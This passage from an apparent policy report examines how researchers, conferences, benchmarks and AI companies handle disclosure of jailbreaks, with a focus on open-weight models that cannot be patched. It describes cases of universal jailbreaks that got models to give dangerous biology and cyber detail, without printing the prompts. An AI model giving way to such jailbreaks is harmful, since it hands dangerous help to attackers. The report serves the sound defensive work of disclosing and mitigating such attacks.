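Lent and colleagues advise researchers who can complete coordinated disclosure to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to state in the paper that they did so. For open-weight models, they ask only that researchers make their best effort to alert the developer or hosting platform. If the developer is small, researchers can email the model paper's authors or post an issue on the model's GitHub or Hugging Face page.

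Opening an issue on a public page is a poor way to report a jailbreak. Such issues are normally visible to everyone, so describing the technique there publishes it. A safer post would only ask for a private contact.

Hosting platforms are also limited. Hugging Face could put a warning on a model's page, but it can't install a filter on a copy that someone has downloaded. Inference providers are best placed to act. Lent and colleagues don't single them out, though their advice to try "other affected parties" when coordinated disclosure isn't possible would include them.

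They also don't say how long a researcher should wait after contacting the developer of an open-weight model. The 60-to-90-day period comes from a setting where the vendor uses the time to write a patch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a traditional embargo also let researchers warn other affected parties privately. For an open-weight model, those warnings matter more than the time to write a patch.

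The illustrative calculation from earlier in the report shows how warning inference providers can prevent more harm than delay alone. If half of attackers depend on the paper and the model stays in wide use for 18 months, publishing immediately causes 1,800 units of harm. Waiting 90 days without telling anyone cuts the exposure to 15 months and the harm to 1,500 units. If the researcher uses those 90 days to warn inference providers, and their filters stop 60% of the remaining misuse, the harm falls to 600 units. The delay itself prevents 300 units and the filters prevent another 900. The 60% is invented, and it would be much lower for a small model that most people run at home.

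Ninety days is probably long enough for a provider to respond. Anthropic needed about two weeks to train a classifier against the technique in the Amazon report, and Peng and colleagues retrained a filter from a single example of each kind of jailbreak. A provider without its own safety team would take longer, but one that has done nothing after three months may not act within six. Waiting for the successor model makes less sense because it may have the same flaw, as DeepSeek's did.

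A notice can also help people who can't install a filter. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a large public collection of images that turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. Its makers took it offline, but that didn't change the models companies had already trained on it. Those companies had to decide whether to retrain their models or accept the risk, which they could do only because they knew about the material. A deployer who learns that a model is weak can similarly switch to another one. Lent and colleagues think most users can replace a model fairly easily, with exceptions in critical sectors such as healthcare. A hospital that has spent months testing a chatbot might well need the full 90 days.

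Notifying companies privately takes a lot of work. Researchers gain credit for testing an attack on as many models as possible. Computers make the testing easy, but someone has to correspond with each company. Open-weight models add to the work because several providers may serve the same model. A researcher could reasonably contact the developer and the few largest providers, and let the rest learn from a public announcement that omits the prompts.

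Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers release code demonstrating the attack when appropriate, and otherwise explain in the paper why they withheld it. They add that anyone who thinks the code is too dangerous to release should ask whether to publish at all. For jailbreaks, the answer will often be yes, because buyers can act on the general finding without the code.

### Individual decisions

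Three researchers who each withheld a working jailbreak made different choices about what else to publish and whom to tell.

Harry Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, withheld from *ADVERSA* the prompts that had worked and the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks he tested. Other researchers can ask him for the full material. He published the testing framework, though he acknowledges that people could also use it to look for weaknesses to exploit. He notified none of the three companies whose models he tested, because the kinds of framing he used were already well known.

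That reason is weaker than it seems, because a company may know about a class of jailbreak without knowing that its newest model is vulnerable to it. Owiredu-Ashley tested only hosted models, so the companies could have used his prompts to update their classifiers for every user. Not reporting a jailbreak would do less harm with an open-weight model, because fewer people could act on the report, but inference providers would still lose a chance to test their filters.

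Rich Barton-Cooper also relied on known techniques but made much more effort to tell developers. In 2025 he was generating artificial examples of misbehaving AI agents, which he needed to train monitoring systems, and planned to release the code. He then realized that he could turn one of its prompts into a universal jailbreak with a few hours' work. In 2026 he described the jailbreak on a web forum. He listed the general techniques it combined and how well it worked on each of 23 models, but withheld the prompt and how the parts fitted together.

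He said he published that much because other researchers had already documented every component, the results could help defenders and the public, and he had begun contacting developers in September 2025. He shared the prompt with the companies he could reach, although some had no obvious channel for such reports. Safety institutes and affected companies can apply for an unredacted version. He worried that even the outline might help somebody rebuild the attack, and that a list of vulnerable models shows attackers which ones to target.

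Both worries are fair, and the second applies especially to open-weight models. The models on which his jailbreak almost always worked included open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta. An update can fix a hosted model, but the copies people have downloaded will stay as vulnerable as he found them. Knowing about this vulnerability helps attackers little, since they could modify the models anyway, but it helps deployers more because they can't tell from a model's ordinary refusals how it will behave under attack.

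The decision broadly matches what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to permit. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work at a high level once the company has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. The time limit matters most for open-weight models, because a researcher who had to wait for a complete fix could never publish.

Withholding the prompt did not let Barton-Cooper stop others from developing similar ones, just as Nohl and Lell could not stop others from writing their own BadUSB code by withholding theirs. Soon after he found it, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny independently developed a prompt based on a similar idea and publicly posted it. That prompt worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Still, Barton-Cooper's version had worked on models from several companies without adjustment, so releasing it as well could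 have saved attackers some effort.

Ahmed Amer, a professional tester of AI safeguards, revealed the least. In a post seeking collaborators, he said he had found a way to get dangerous information from a model, but he withheld the details because he considered them too hazardous to share. He conceded that readers might be skeptical of a big discovery he wouldn't describe. The forum's moderators rejected the post.

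Their skepticism would be reasonable, since an outsider can't distinguish a serious finding from a mistaken one without evidence. Such an announcement is also of little use to a deployer, who can't learn from it what to filter. Researchers can make a withheld jailbreak more credible by letting someone else examine it. Barton-Cooper, for example, had an expert biologist review some of the answers his jailbreak produced. The biologist found some of the instructions incomplete or scientifically wrong, but judged that the models had still given extensive, usable detail on high-risk subjects. Readers could learn how serious the problem was without seeing the prompt or the answers.

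## Publication rules of conferences and benchmarks

Conferences are well placed to change these habits, because academics' careers depend on getting papers accepted. The four leading conferences on computer security are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues analyzed 99 of these conferences' calls for papers, which set the conditions for submitting work. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in 2013, NDSS in 2015, and the other two in 2017. The rules still differ between conferences and change from year to year, which some of the 20 researchers interviewed for the study saw as a problem.

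### What the conferences require

The table compares the current rules of these four conferences and of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

| Conference | Must authors tell the developer? | By when? | Must they release code? | Who can reject a paper on ethical grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Not stated, but the 2026 guidelines it recommends expect it | On discovery, under those guidelines | Yes, with exceptions | Program chairs and committee |
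| IEEE S&P 2027 | Yes | The deadline for replying to reviewers | No, but strongly encouraged | Program chairs, advised by an ethics committee |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Expected, under the USENIX 2026 guidelines | On discovery, under those guidelines | Yes, if the results depend on it, with exceptions | Chairs, with a large role for those who run each subject track |
| NDSS 2027 | They should, or at least discuss a plan | No date | No, but strongly encouraged | Program committee, after an ethics board checks the paper |
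| NeurIPS 2026 | They should follow the system owner's procedure | No date | No, but encouraged | The conference, even after acceptance |

None of the five has a rule for flaws that nobody can fix.

IEEE S&P has the firmest deadline. Its chairs give authors more time to disclose only in exceptional situations, and reviewers can treat a failure to disclose as a reason for rejection. The rule covers any vulnerability in deployed systems, which presumably includes a jailbreak of a model that companies use, even if the researcher attacked only a downloaded copy. The conference recognizes that telling "other stakeholders" as well as vendors usually protects users, but an author could probably comply by emailing the developer and none of the inference providers. Notice at the last permitted moment may also leave little time to respond, because authors must submit the final version within a month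 of acceptance and it goes online immediately.

USENIX says in the ethics guidelines for its 2026 conference, which ACM CCS also follows, that researchers should report a flaw as soon as they discover it, because attackers may find it independently and vendors need time to respond. Researchers who haven't done so before submitting their paper must argue convincingly that waiting is better for users, or risk rejection. This reasoning assumes that a private report leads to a fix. But USENIX also suggests going through a coordinator, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, when many organizations have to act. For an open-weight model that several providers serve, this makes more sense than writing only to the developer, if the coordinator is willing to handle jailbreaks.

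The same guidelines warn that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. They also strongly encourage authors to read the paper by Kohno and colleagues, which includes the case of the implant whose maker has gone out of business. This recommendation is the closest any of the conferences comes to discussing flaws without a patch, but it doesn't amount to a rule, because the paper shows that different ethical theories lead to opposite decisions.

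USENIX made an ethics section mandatory in 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that this surprised many authors and led to the rejection of more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Some of their interviewees feared that too many rules would encourage people to have an AI model write the section instead of thinking about the issues. For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. It sets no disclosure deadline of its own, though the committee can still ask authors for more information and reject a paper.

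NeurIPS (2026) tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow "the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners." This is clear enough for a hosted model, but the owner of an open-weight model could be the developer, an inference provider or anyone who has downloaded a copy. Some developers have no procedure, as Barton-Cooper discovered when he tried to report his jailbreak. Others might forbid publication until a fix is in place, which could prevent publication permanently if the weights have been released.

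If NeurIPS adopted a better rule, other conferences might follow. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) note in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that ICML and ICLR, two other machine-learning conferences, and ACL, a language-processing conference, adopted earlier NeurIPS reforms such as its reproducibility checklist.

Any such rule also depends on reviewers noticing a problem. According to Hantke and colleagues, an ethics committee typically looks at papers that reviewers have flagged, and it can only recommend rejection. NeurIPS asked its 2026 ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each, with a main review period of two weeks in July. Happe and Cito think many authors regard a jailbreak as a byproduct of the experiment. Reviewers who share that view may not ask whether anyone reported the jailbreak.

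The review process could serve as an embargo. A paper submitted to USENIX Security on January 26, 2027, will be published on August 11 if the committee accepts it. That is 197 days later, more than twice the 90 days at the top of Lent and colleagues' recommended range. Authors who finish earlier in the year's cycle can ask USENIX to hold their paper until the same date. But USENIX, IEEE S&P and NDSS all let authors end the embargo during review by posting a preprint on a site such as arXiv, although NDSS discourages it.

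### When sharing code could cause harm

Reviewers find it hard to trust a result they can't rerun, so USENIX and ACM CCS require authors to list the code, data and other materials behind their results and to provide them where possible. A strict version of this rule would force jailbreak researchers to publish working prompts. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* for the 2026 conference is worded that strictly. Under it, a paper can be rejected immediately, even after acceptance, if its authors don't share their materials publicly and permanently.

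The calls for papers are more flexible. For 2026, USENIX let authors withhold attack methods that people could misuse "before defenses are deployed." ACM CCS similarly accepts in its *Call for Papers* that releasing such methods "prematurely" may be dangerous. Both phrases imply that the danger will pass. With an open-weight model, an author could argue that private copies will never have defenses and withhold the prompts forever. A reviewer might reply that filters at the main inference providers are enough. In its 2027 call, USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason. This suits open-weight models better because it doesn't depend on a future fix, but it gives authors no guidance on when the risk has fallen enough to release the material.

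Authors can keep material such as jailbreak prompts from the public and still let reviewers check that the jailbreak works. USENIX asks authors to submit everything they can in confidence and to identify what will stay private. ACM CCS suggests partial, synthetic or redacted versions when full sharing isn't possible, and warns that it may reject a paper if reviewers can't evaluate a central claim and the authors haven't justified the gap. Confidential material could still leak, since authors typically provide it through an anonymous web link that a careless reviewer could pass on.

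IEEE S&P, NDSS and NeurIPS largely avoid the conflict by encouraging authors to release code instead of requiring it. NeurIPS still expects every paper to include enough information to reproduce its results. For a jailbreak, that information could amount to operational detail even if the author releases no code.

The conferences' scientific standards may also favor jailbreaks that are among the riskiest to publish in full. ACM CCS asks authors in its machine learning security track to explain how general an attack is, for example by showing that it works on several model architectures. USENIX had a similar requirement in 2026. These requirements are reasonable, because an attack on a single model may teach other researchers little. But a jailbreak that works on many models is also more useful to criminals.

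### How MLCommons decides what to release

The release procedure in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* does address open-weight models. MLCommons considers the risk of publication especially significant when attacks transfer between models, work on a large scale, or apply to open-weight models "that cannot be centrally patched." Before releasing material about a weakness, it takes into account:

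- **Severity:** how much harm the weakness could lead to
- **Transferability:** whether the same attack works on other models
- **Scalability:** whether attackers can easily repeat it many times
- **Patchability:** whether anyone can fix it
- **Downstream consequences:** what else might follow from publication

The list also includes whether the material only documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit. This question matters a lot here because all eight models in the benchmark have open weights. They are all hard to patch, so patchability can't help much in choosing which results to publish. Counterfactual possession isn't on the list, but the question partly covers it, because documenting a technique that attackers already use doesn't make their work much easier.

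Because nobody can take back published results, MLCommons treated every disclosure decision as irreversible. It judged the material by the worst realistic harm rather than the typically expected harm. For each hazard category, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be and how sophisticated the likely misusers were. It also considered whether the content had any lawful purpose, and whether the main obstacle for attackers was a lack of information or a lack of physical materials.

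Judging by the worst realistic outcome is more cautious than the report's earlier illustrative formula, which uses average harm. This caution seems right for weapons that could kill thousands of people, because an average can hide a small chance of catastrophe. For lesser harms, it may lead to too much secrecy, because it takes little account of how likely the worst outcome is or how many deployers the results would help.

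The procedure led to the following division:

| Material | Published | Kept for authorized reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | An overall grade for each model and its rise in unsafe answers under attack; results by hazard and by type of attack, pooled across all models | Each model's results by hazard and by type of attack |
| Attacks | The broad categories and how MLCommons defines them | The specific attacks, their code and settings, and the rewritten prompts |
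| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models it uses, their instructions, and how it combines their judgments |
| Records | Summary statistics | Prompts, answers, human labels and scores |

Because the attacks were already known, the most valuable secret is which one works best on which model.

### Why results for each model and hazard are missing

MLCommons doesn't publish how well a model resists jailbreaks about individual hazards such as self-harm, though a hospital or school choosing a model might want to know. For most hazards, it withholds these results because of concerns about their accuracy, not the danger of publishing them. A member organization suggested that results this sensitive should include margins of error, and MLCommons adopted that condition but couldn't yet meet it.

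The automated judge still makes more errors than MLCommons considers acceptable. It also gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so any margin of error would include sampling error but not the judge's own uncertainty. The samples are also small. If a model answered all 24 plain requests for a hazard safely, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. Rewriting the same 24 requests with eleven jailbreaks produces more answers but doesn't vary what the attacker is asking for. MLCommons plans to publish the detailed results once it can report them with proper margins of error.

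MLCommons expects to make an exception for weapons capable of mass harm. Specialized knowledge is a major obstacle to using these weapons, and the worst outcomes would be catastrophic, so it expects never to publish anything about them more detailed than results pooled across all models.

Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because such content has no lawful purpose, but this led to the opposite decision. MLCommons expects to publish results for each model in future because child-safety experts advised that they would help organizations that respond to abuse. The decision therefore depended on both the severity of the content and whether somebody could use the results to protect people.

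MLCommons gave the developers 14 days' notice, much less than the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend. But developers don't receive the exact prompts, so they couldn't have used a longer period to train against them. Because the models were open-weight, a developer could decline publication only if its license or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. MLCommons also showed preliminary results and its disclosure plan to outside experts and members of its working group.

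### What secrecy costs other researchers

To build its benchmark, MLCommons relied on documentation that other researchers had published about their jailbreaks. Without it, MLCommons couldn't have checked the success rates reported for those jailbreaks. Outsiders can't check MLCommons' own figures in the same way.

Other researchers can attempt an approximate replication, because MLCommons describes how it chose its requests. It tried a public set of about 12,000 requests on 12 models, kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, and ranked them by how many models had answered safely. Two people then picked 24 from the top 75 for each hazard. Another team could follow these steps and apply jailbreaks from the literature, but if its results differed, it couldn't tell whether the attacks, the judge or the choice of requests was responsible.

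A mistake in the benchmark shows why access matters. After running the tests, MLCommons realized that one attack had used a model called Qwen2.5-7B to generate its prompts, and that the same model was among the eight it was testing. This may have made Qwen look weaker than it was. MLCommons kept the result and worked out the largest possible effect. Let R be the share of Qwen's answers that were unsafe across all eleven attacks. In the extreme case, the affected attack succeeded every time, and the average for the other ten is:

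(11R − 1) / 10 = R − (1 − R) / 10

If R were 40%, for example, removing the attack would lower it by at most 6 percentage points, to 34%. MLCommons reports that the correction wouldn't change Qwen's grade. It deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, which readers could hardly have found without knowing which attacks it used.

Controlled access to the full evidence is meant to let authorized outsiders find such problems. MLCommons recommends independent review over relying on developers' own assurances, and suggests timestamped submissions so that researchers can get credit for a finding without publishing it. The only review it mentions so far is a member organization's review of the attack code. A review by a team with no ties to MLCommons would be more convincing, especially if the team reran the tests instead of just reading the code.

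Benchmarks differ in how openly they share attacks and data. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, JailbreakBench requires submitters to release their attacks openly, while SORRY-Bench restricts access to its dataset and issues new versions. Open release makes results easy to check, but it also lets developers train their models on the test data.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a conference rule for controlled access, under which the strength of the claims a paper can make depends on who has seen its evidence. Authors who can safely publish their materials would do so and could make ordinary scientific claims. Authors with dangerous materials would show them to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and could make strong but qualified claims. If confidential review were also impossible, they could mention a result as background but couldn't base the paper on it. The proposal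 builds on the Association for Computing Machinery's badge system, which already lets authors show proprietary material to reviewers without releasing it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues mainly have in mind companies that claim their models are safe, but the idea would also work for researchers who claim a model is unsafe. A researcher who let a panel test a jailbreak could report its success rate without publishing the prompts, while one who showed it to nobody, as Amer apparently did, could report very little. The main difficulty is finding panel members, who would need both expertise and secure facilities.

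MLCommons has also joined other experts in contributing suggestions on responsible disclosure to ISO/IEC 42119-8, and it plans to contribute more. A joint working group of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC is responsible for the standard and doesn't have to adopt these suggestions. If it did, a company or government agency that buys AI systems could require testers to follow the standard, including for models that no conference paper covers.

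## Reporting rules of AI companies and public bodies

Conferences that expect authors to report a jailbreak before publishing it assume that the developer has a way to receive the report. Most AI companies built their reporting programs for ordinary security flaws, such as one that gives access to another customer's account, and several of these programs exclude jailbreaks. Most companies that accept jailbreak reports wrote their rules for hosted models, which the companies can fix.

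### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI runs a bounty program that pays outsiders for reporting universal jailbreaks that get past its biology safeguards. In the round described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), participants had to find one prompt that made the model answer five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants still have to be accepted and sign an NDA.

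OpenAI also opened a public safety bounty in March 2026, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps" (OpenAI, 2026). A classifier update could be such a step for a hosted model. It's harder to think of one for gpt-oss, since OpenAI can't change the copies people already have.

One of Anthropic's three reporting routes is a bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is much like OpenAI's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a clause that forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. They also find it unclear whether participants may tell other developers about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. A researcher who found such a jailbreak on Claude might therefore be unable to warn the inference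 providers that serve open-weight models such as DeepSeek or Kimi.

Anthropic announced the second route, for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, as the model was returning to service. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other vendors. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company chose more open terms here because the government had just forced it to take the model offline, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. They may be right, but another possible reason is that a software maker can usually fix a flaw that a jailbreak reveals, whereas nobody can undo the leak of a weapon recipe.

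Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its general bug bounty, but in its May 2026 policy it asks people to report them by email with enough detail to reproduce the problem. In the same policy, it asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it has confirmed in writing that they may, and promises never to restrict reports about similar flaws in other organizations' services. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic also asks researchers to report separately to every organization affected.

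Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that someone outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak. This is a slight overstatement, because such a person could use the email address, but it is a poor substitute for a program with published grading rules and a reply deadline.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google's bounty program for AI flaws pays up to $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company still encourages people to report them by other means. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's reason for the exclusion, which is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. They dispute this because Peng and colleagues showed that a filter can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

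Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two reporting routes in Google's products, which were a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither let them describe how a jailbreak worked, and neither guaranteed a response. Both are also designed for people using a Google product, so someone who finds a jailbreak in a downloaded copy of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, has no thumbs-down button.

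Meta accepts reports of privacy and security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. Its description of what qualifies doesn't mention jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the companies that explicitly exclude jailbreaks. They also list SpaceXAI, which refers people to the safety address from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

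| Program | Does it take jailbreaks? | Publication terms or other route |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal ones, from accepted applicants | NDA |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | No | Refers researchers to private programs |
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Universal ones, from accepted applicants | NDA, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber channel | Yes, from anyone | Publication after agreeing on the timing |
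| Anthropic, general bug bounty | No | Email address for jailbreaks |
| Google, AI bounty | No | Feedback button and legal form |
| Meta, bug bounty | No, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Separate channels for feedback outside its scope |
| SpaceXAI, bug bounty | No | Email address for safety issues |

A company has less power to enforce its rules on someone who studies open weights. A researcher needs an account to attack a hosted model, and the company can close that account. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need one, and has signed no NDA unless they joined a bounty program. The developer therefore has to make reporting attractive, which it can do by offering money, credit and a promise not to sue.

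### Reporting a jailbreak of an open-weight model

Every company above except Anthropic has also released open-weight models, but their programs are of little use for reporting jailbreaks of those models. OpenAI planned to limit its biology bounty to GPT-5.6 after July 27, 2026, which excludes gpt-oss. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't accept reports of jailbreaks for any model through their bounty programs.

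Researchers have studied the reporting rules of Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot much less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, but they don't discuss these four companies individually. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, covers 12 reporting systems, but the only developers whose own forms it includes are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including people from Meta and Nvidia but nobody from Mistral or a Chinese developer. The best-known comparisons therefore give little help to someone who wants to report a jailbreak for the most widely used open-weight models.

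One alternative is 0DIN, a bounty program run by Mozilla. It pays $500 to $15,000 for flaws in commonly used models and accepts jailbreaks of both commercial and open-source ones. The models it covers include Meta's Llama, IBM's Granite and BLOOM, but some kinds of jailbreak qualify only for some models. Researchers can first send an outline, and 0DIN will tell them within three business days whether the flaw is likely to qualify.

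After agreeing on terms with the researcher, 0DIN tries to contact the developer. It looks for a standard security contact file on the developer's website, then tries common addresses, such as those for security and support. It first sends an overview, and the developer can ask for the full report. A researcher who doesn't use 0DIN could follow the same steps instead of posting on a public issue page.

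0DIN pays only for flaws in the latest generation of a model. This rule suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because developers eventually withdraw old hosted models, while a hospital, for instance, may keep using an old open-weight version for years. 0DIN also promises to notify the vendor, but for an open-weight model this could mean notifying the developer and none of the inference providers.

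A developer can most quickly protect people who use its model elsewhere by warning the companies that run the weights, but none of the programs above includes a promise to do so.

### Reports before the weights are released

The best time to report a jailbreak of an open-weight model is before release, while the developer can still change every copy. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic invited researchers to test a hosted model by attacking classifiers that the company hadn't yet deployed to the public. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The test ended on May 18, 2025, and four days later Anthropic started another program for the new Claude Opus 4.

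A developer of open-weight models could do the same by serving a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot served Kimi K3 for eleven days before releasing its weights, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to work on safeguards. To make such a delay a proper test period, a developer would have to invite reports from outsiders and be willing to postpone the release if they found something serious. Eleven days is also less time than Anthropic needed for its new Fable 5 classifier, and fixing a flaw in the weights themselves would probably take even longer.

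In August 2025, after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI held a public contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models. It said it would publish a report and an open dataset based on the findings that its judges validated. These terms are nearly the opposite of those for its biology bounty. The difference is partly reasonable, because secrecy normally gives a developer time to fix a problem, but a fix to an open-weight model will never reach existing copies. Other developers could also use the dataset to test their models. But if the dataset includes working attacks, people who want to misuse the model can use them too, so the case for publishing the report is stronger than the case for publishing the dataset.

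### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Until recently, each AI company judged the urgency of the jailbreaks it received by its own, often secret, standard. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of a shared standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

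An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. The last column below is an inference about how publication would affect each one.

| Axis | What the assessor asks | Effect of publishing the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | None directly |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or task does it work? | None |
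| Ease of weaponization | How much work and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | May rise if the researcher releases working prompts or a tool |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers get hold of the technique? | Rises to the maximum if the technique itself becomes public |

A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Once it is public, it gets the maximum score. Publishing only the general class of jailbreak might leave the score low, unless readers could easily work out the details.

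The total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it if, for example, no near-term fix exists because the jailbreak exploits a basic capability that will take a long time to patch. That reason seems to fit open-weight models very well, but assessors might never consider it, because a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however easy it is to find.

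Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have scored well above zero. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because attackers can already find the flaw with any scanner.

The draft doesn't apply the scale to a jailbreak of an open-weight model, but its logic suggests that a later jailbreak could score lower than an earlier one. Suppose a developer releases weights with hacking abilities that no other public tool offers. A jailbreak found on the first day could score high. A month later, people are sharing copies with the refusals removed, so those abilities are part of the baseline against which assessors measure capability gain. A second jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities then gives attackers nothing new and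 may score zero, and publishing it wouldn't change the score.

This conclusion holds for attackers who can use a modified copy, but not for those who can't run the largest models or can only type into someone else's product. The scale mainly measures whether a jailbreak helps cyber experts, who are the most likely to have alternatives. So a score of zero can be correct for the most capable attackers but still be a bad reason to publish a working prompt.

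A low score also doesn't mean the situation is safe. In the example, the second jailbreak scores lower than the first because attackers can already do more, not because anyone has fixed the model. The score measures what one more jailbreak adds, much as Kapoor and colleagues' marginal risk measures what the release of a model adds. Judging how dangerous the release was requires a separate assessment.

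A jailbreak of a hosted model can also get a lower severity score if an open-weight model can already do the same thing. Anthropic made this comparison with Kimi K2.7 when it argued that the Amazon researchers' jailbreak was minor. Other companies have used the same reasoning to decide which reports they want. Google (2023), for example, excluded harmful AI outputs that were already possible with other tools, such as answers anyone could find online. The comparison is fair when the alternative is equally good and easy to get. But a company that grades jailbreaks of its own products has a reason to choose comparisons that make them look minor, so it would be better if someone independent chose the comparison tools.

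### A clearinghouse with embargoes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to handle jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked, and grade them on a common scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long they take to fix in each model.

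In the meantime, they want developers to publish their grading standards, accept reports on many kinds of harm year-round, and let researchers take disputed grades to an independent expert. They also want NDAs to allow reports to governments and to other developers whose models have the same flaw.

A clearinghouse could be even more useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because it could spare researchers from writing to every provider. But under the proposal, it would notify "affected labs," and most inference providers aren't labs. For a DeepSeek jailbreak, it would also have to notify those providers, and preferably the suppliers that sell filters to small deployers.

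Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't discuss what should end an embargo when no fix can reach existing copies. Organizations that already handle reports end embargoes at different points. 0DIN publishes a flaw in a model when it decides that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. This is more workable for open weights than waiting for a patch, because old copies can stay vulnerable forever, but publication does much less harm once most users have moved to a resistant successor. But that shift may take years or never happen. The jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so under 0DIN's rule it would have stayed secret through a second model, and deployers would have had no public warning about either.

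For flaws in applications built on a model, 0DIN gives a vendor that responds up to 120 days before publishing. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has long published after 45 days by default, whether or not a patch exists. A deadline prevents a developer from delaying publication indefinitely by doing nothing. For open-weight models, though, the deadline should reflect how long providers need to install filters, since waiting longer for the developer may not help.

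A clearinghouse could also release details at different times, depending on who could use them and for what. It could name the model and the general class of jailbreak once the main providers had installed filters, or after 90 days if they hadn't. It could withhold the working prompts from the public until the model was out of common use, but share them with vetted testers. The 90-day limit is a judgment based on how quickly companies have trained filters in the past, and a jailbreak that is easy to rediscover might justify a shorter wait.

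The proposed statistics would also need to change, because "time to fix" has no clear meaning for released weights. The clearinghouse could instead report how long the largest providers took to block the jailbreak and whether the successor model resisted it. This would show buyers which developers act on reports.

Longpre and colleagues warn that central collections of flaws are targets for thieves, and this applies to any organization that stores many working jailbreaks. Stolen prompts for open-weight models could stay useful for years, so a clearinghouse has good reason to delete those it no longer needs or leave them with the researcher.

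### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released on July 1, 2026, lets a researcher send one report to many organizations. Longpre and colleagues designed it after finding that the 12 existing reporting systems asked for very different information, from seven fields on one OpenAI form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI. Only three of the 12 let reporters stay anonymous. The team also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both.

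A person reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI answers six to 30 questions. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable file and uses the model named in the report to suggest recipients, including developers, security agencies and incident databases. The reporter chooses who receives the file, or downloads it and sends it personally. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which reduces the risk from theft.

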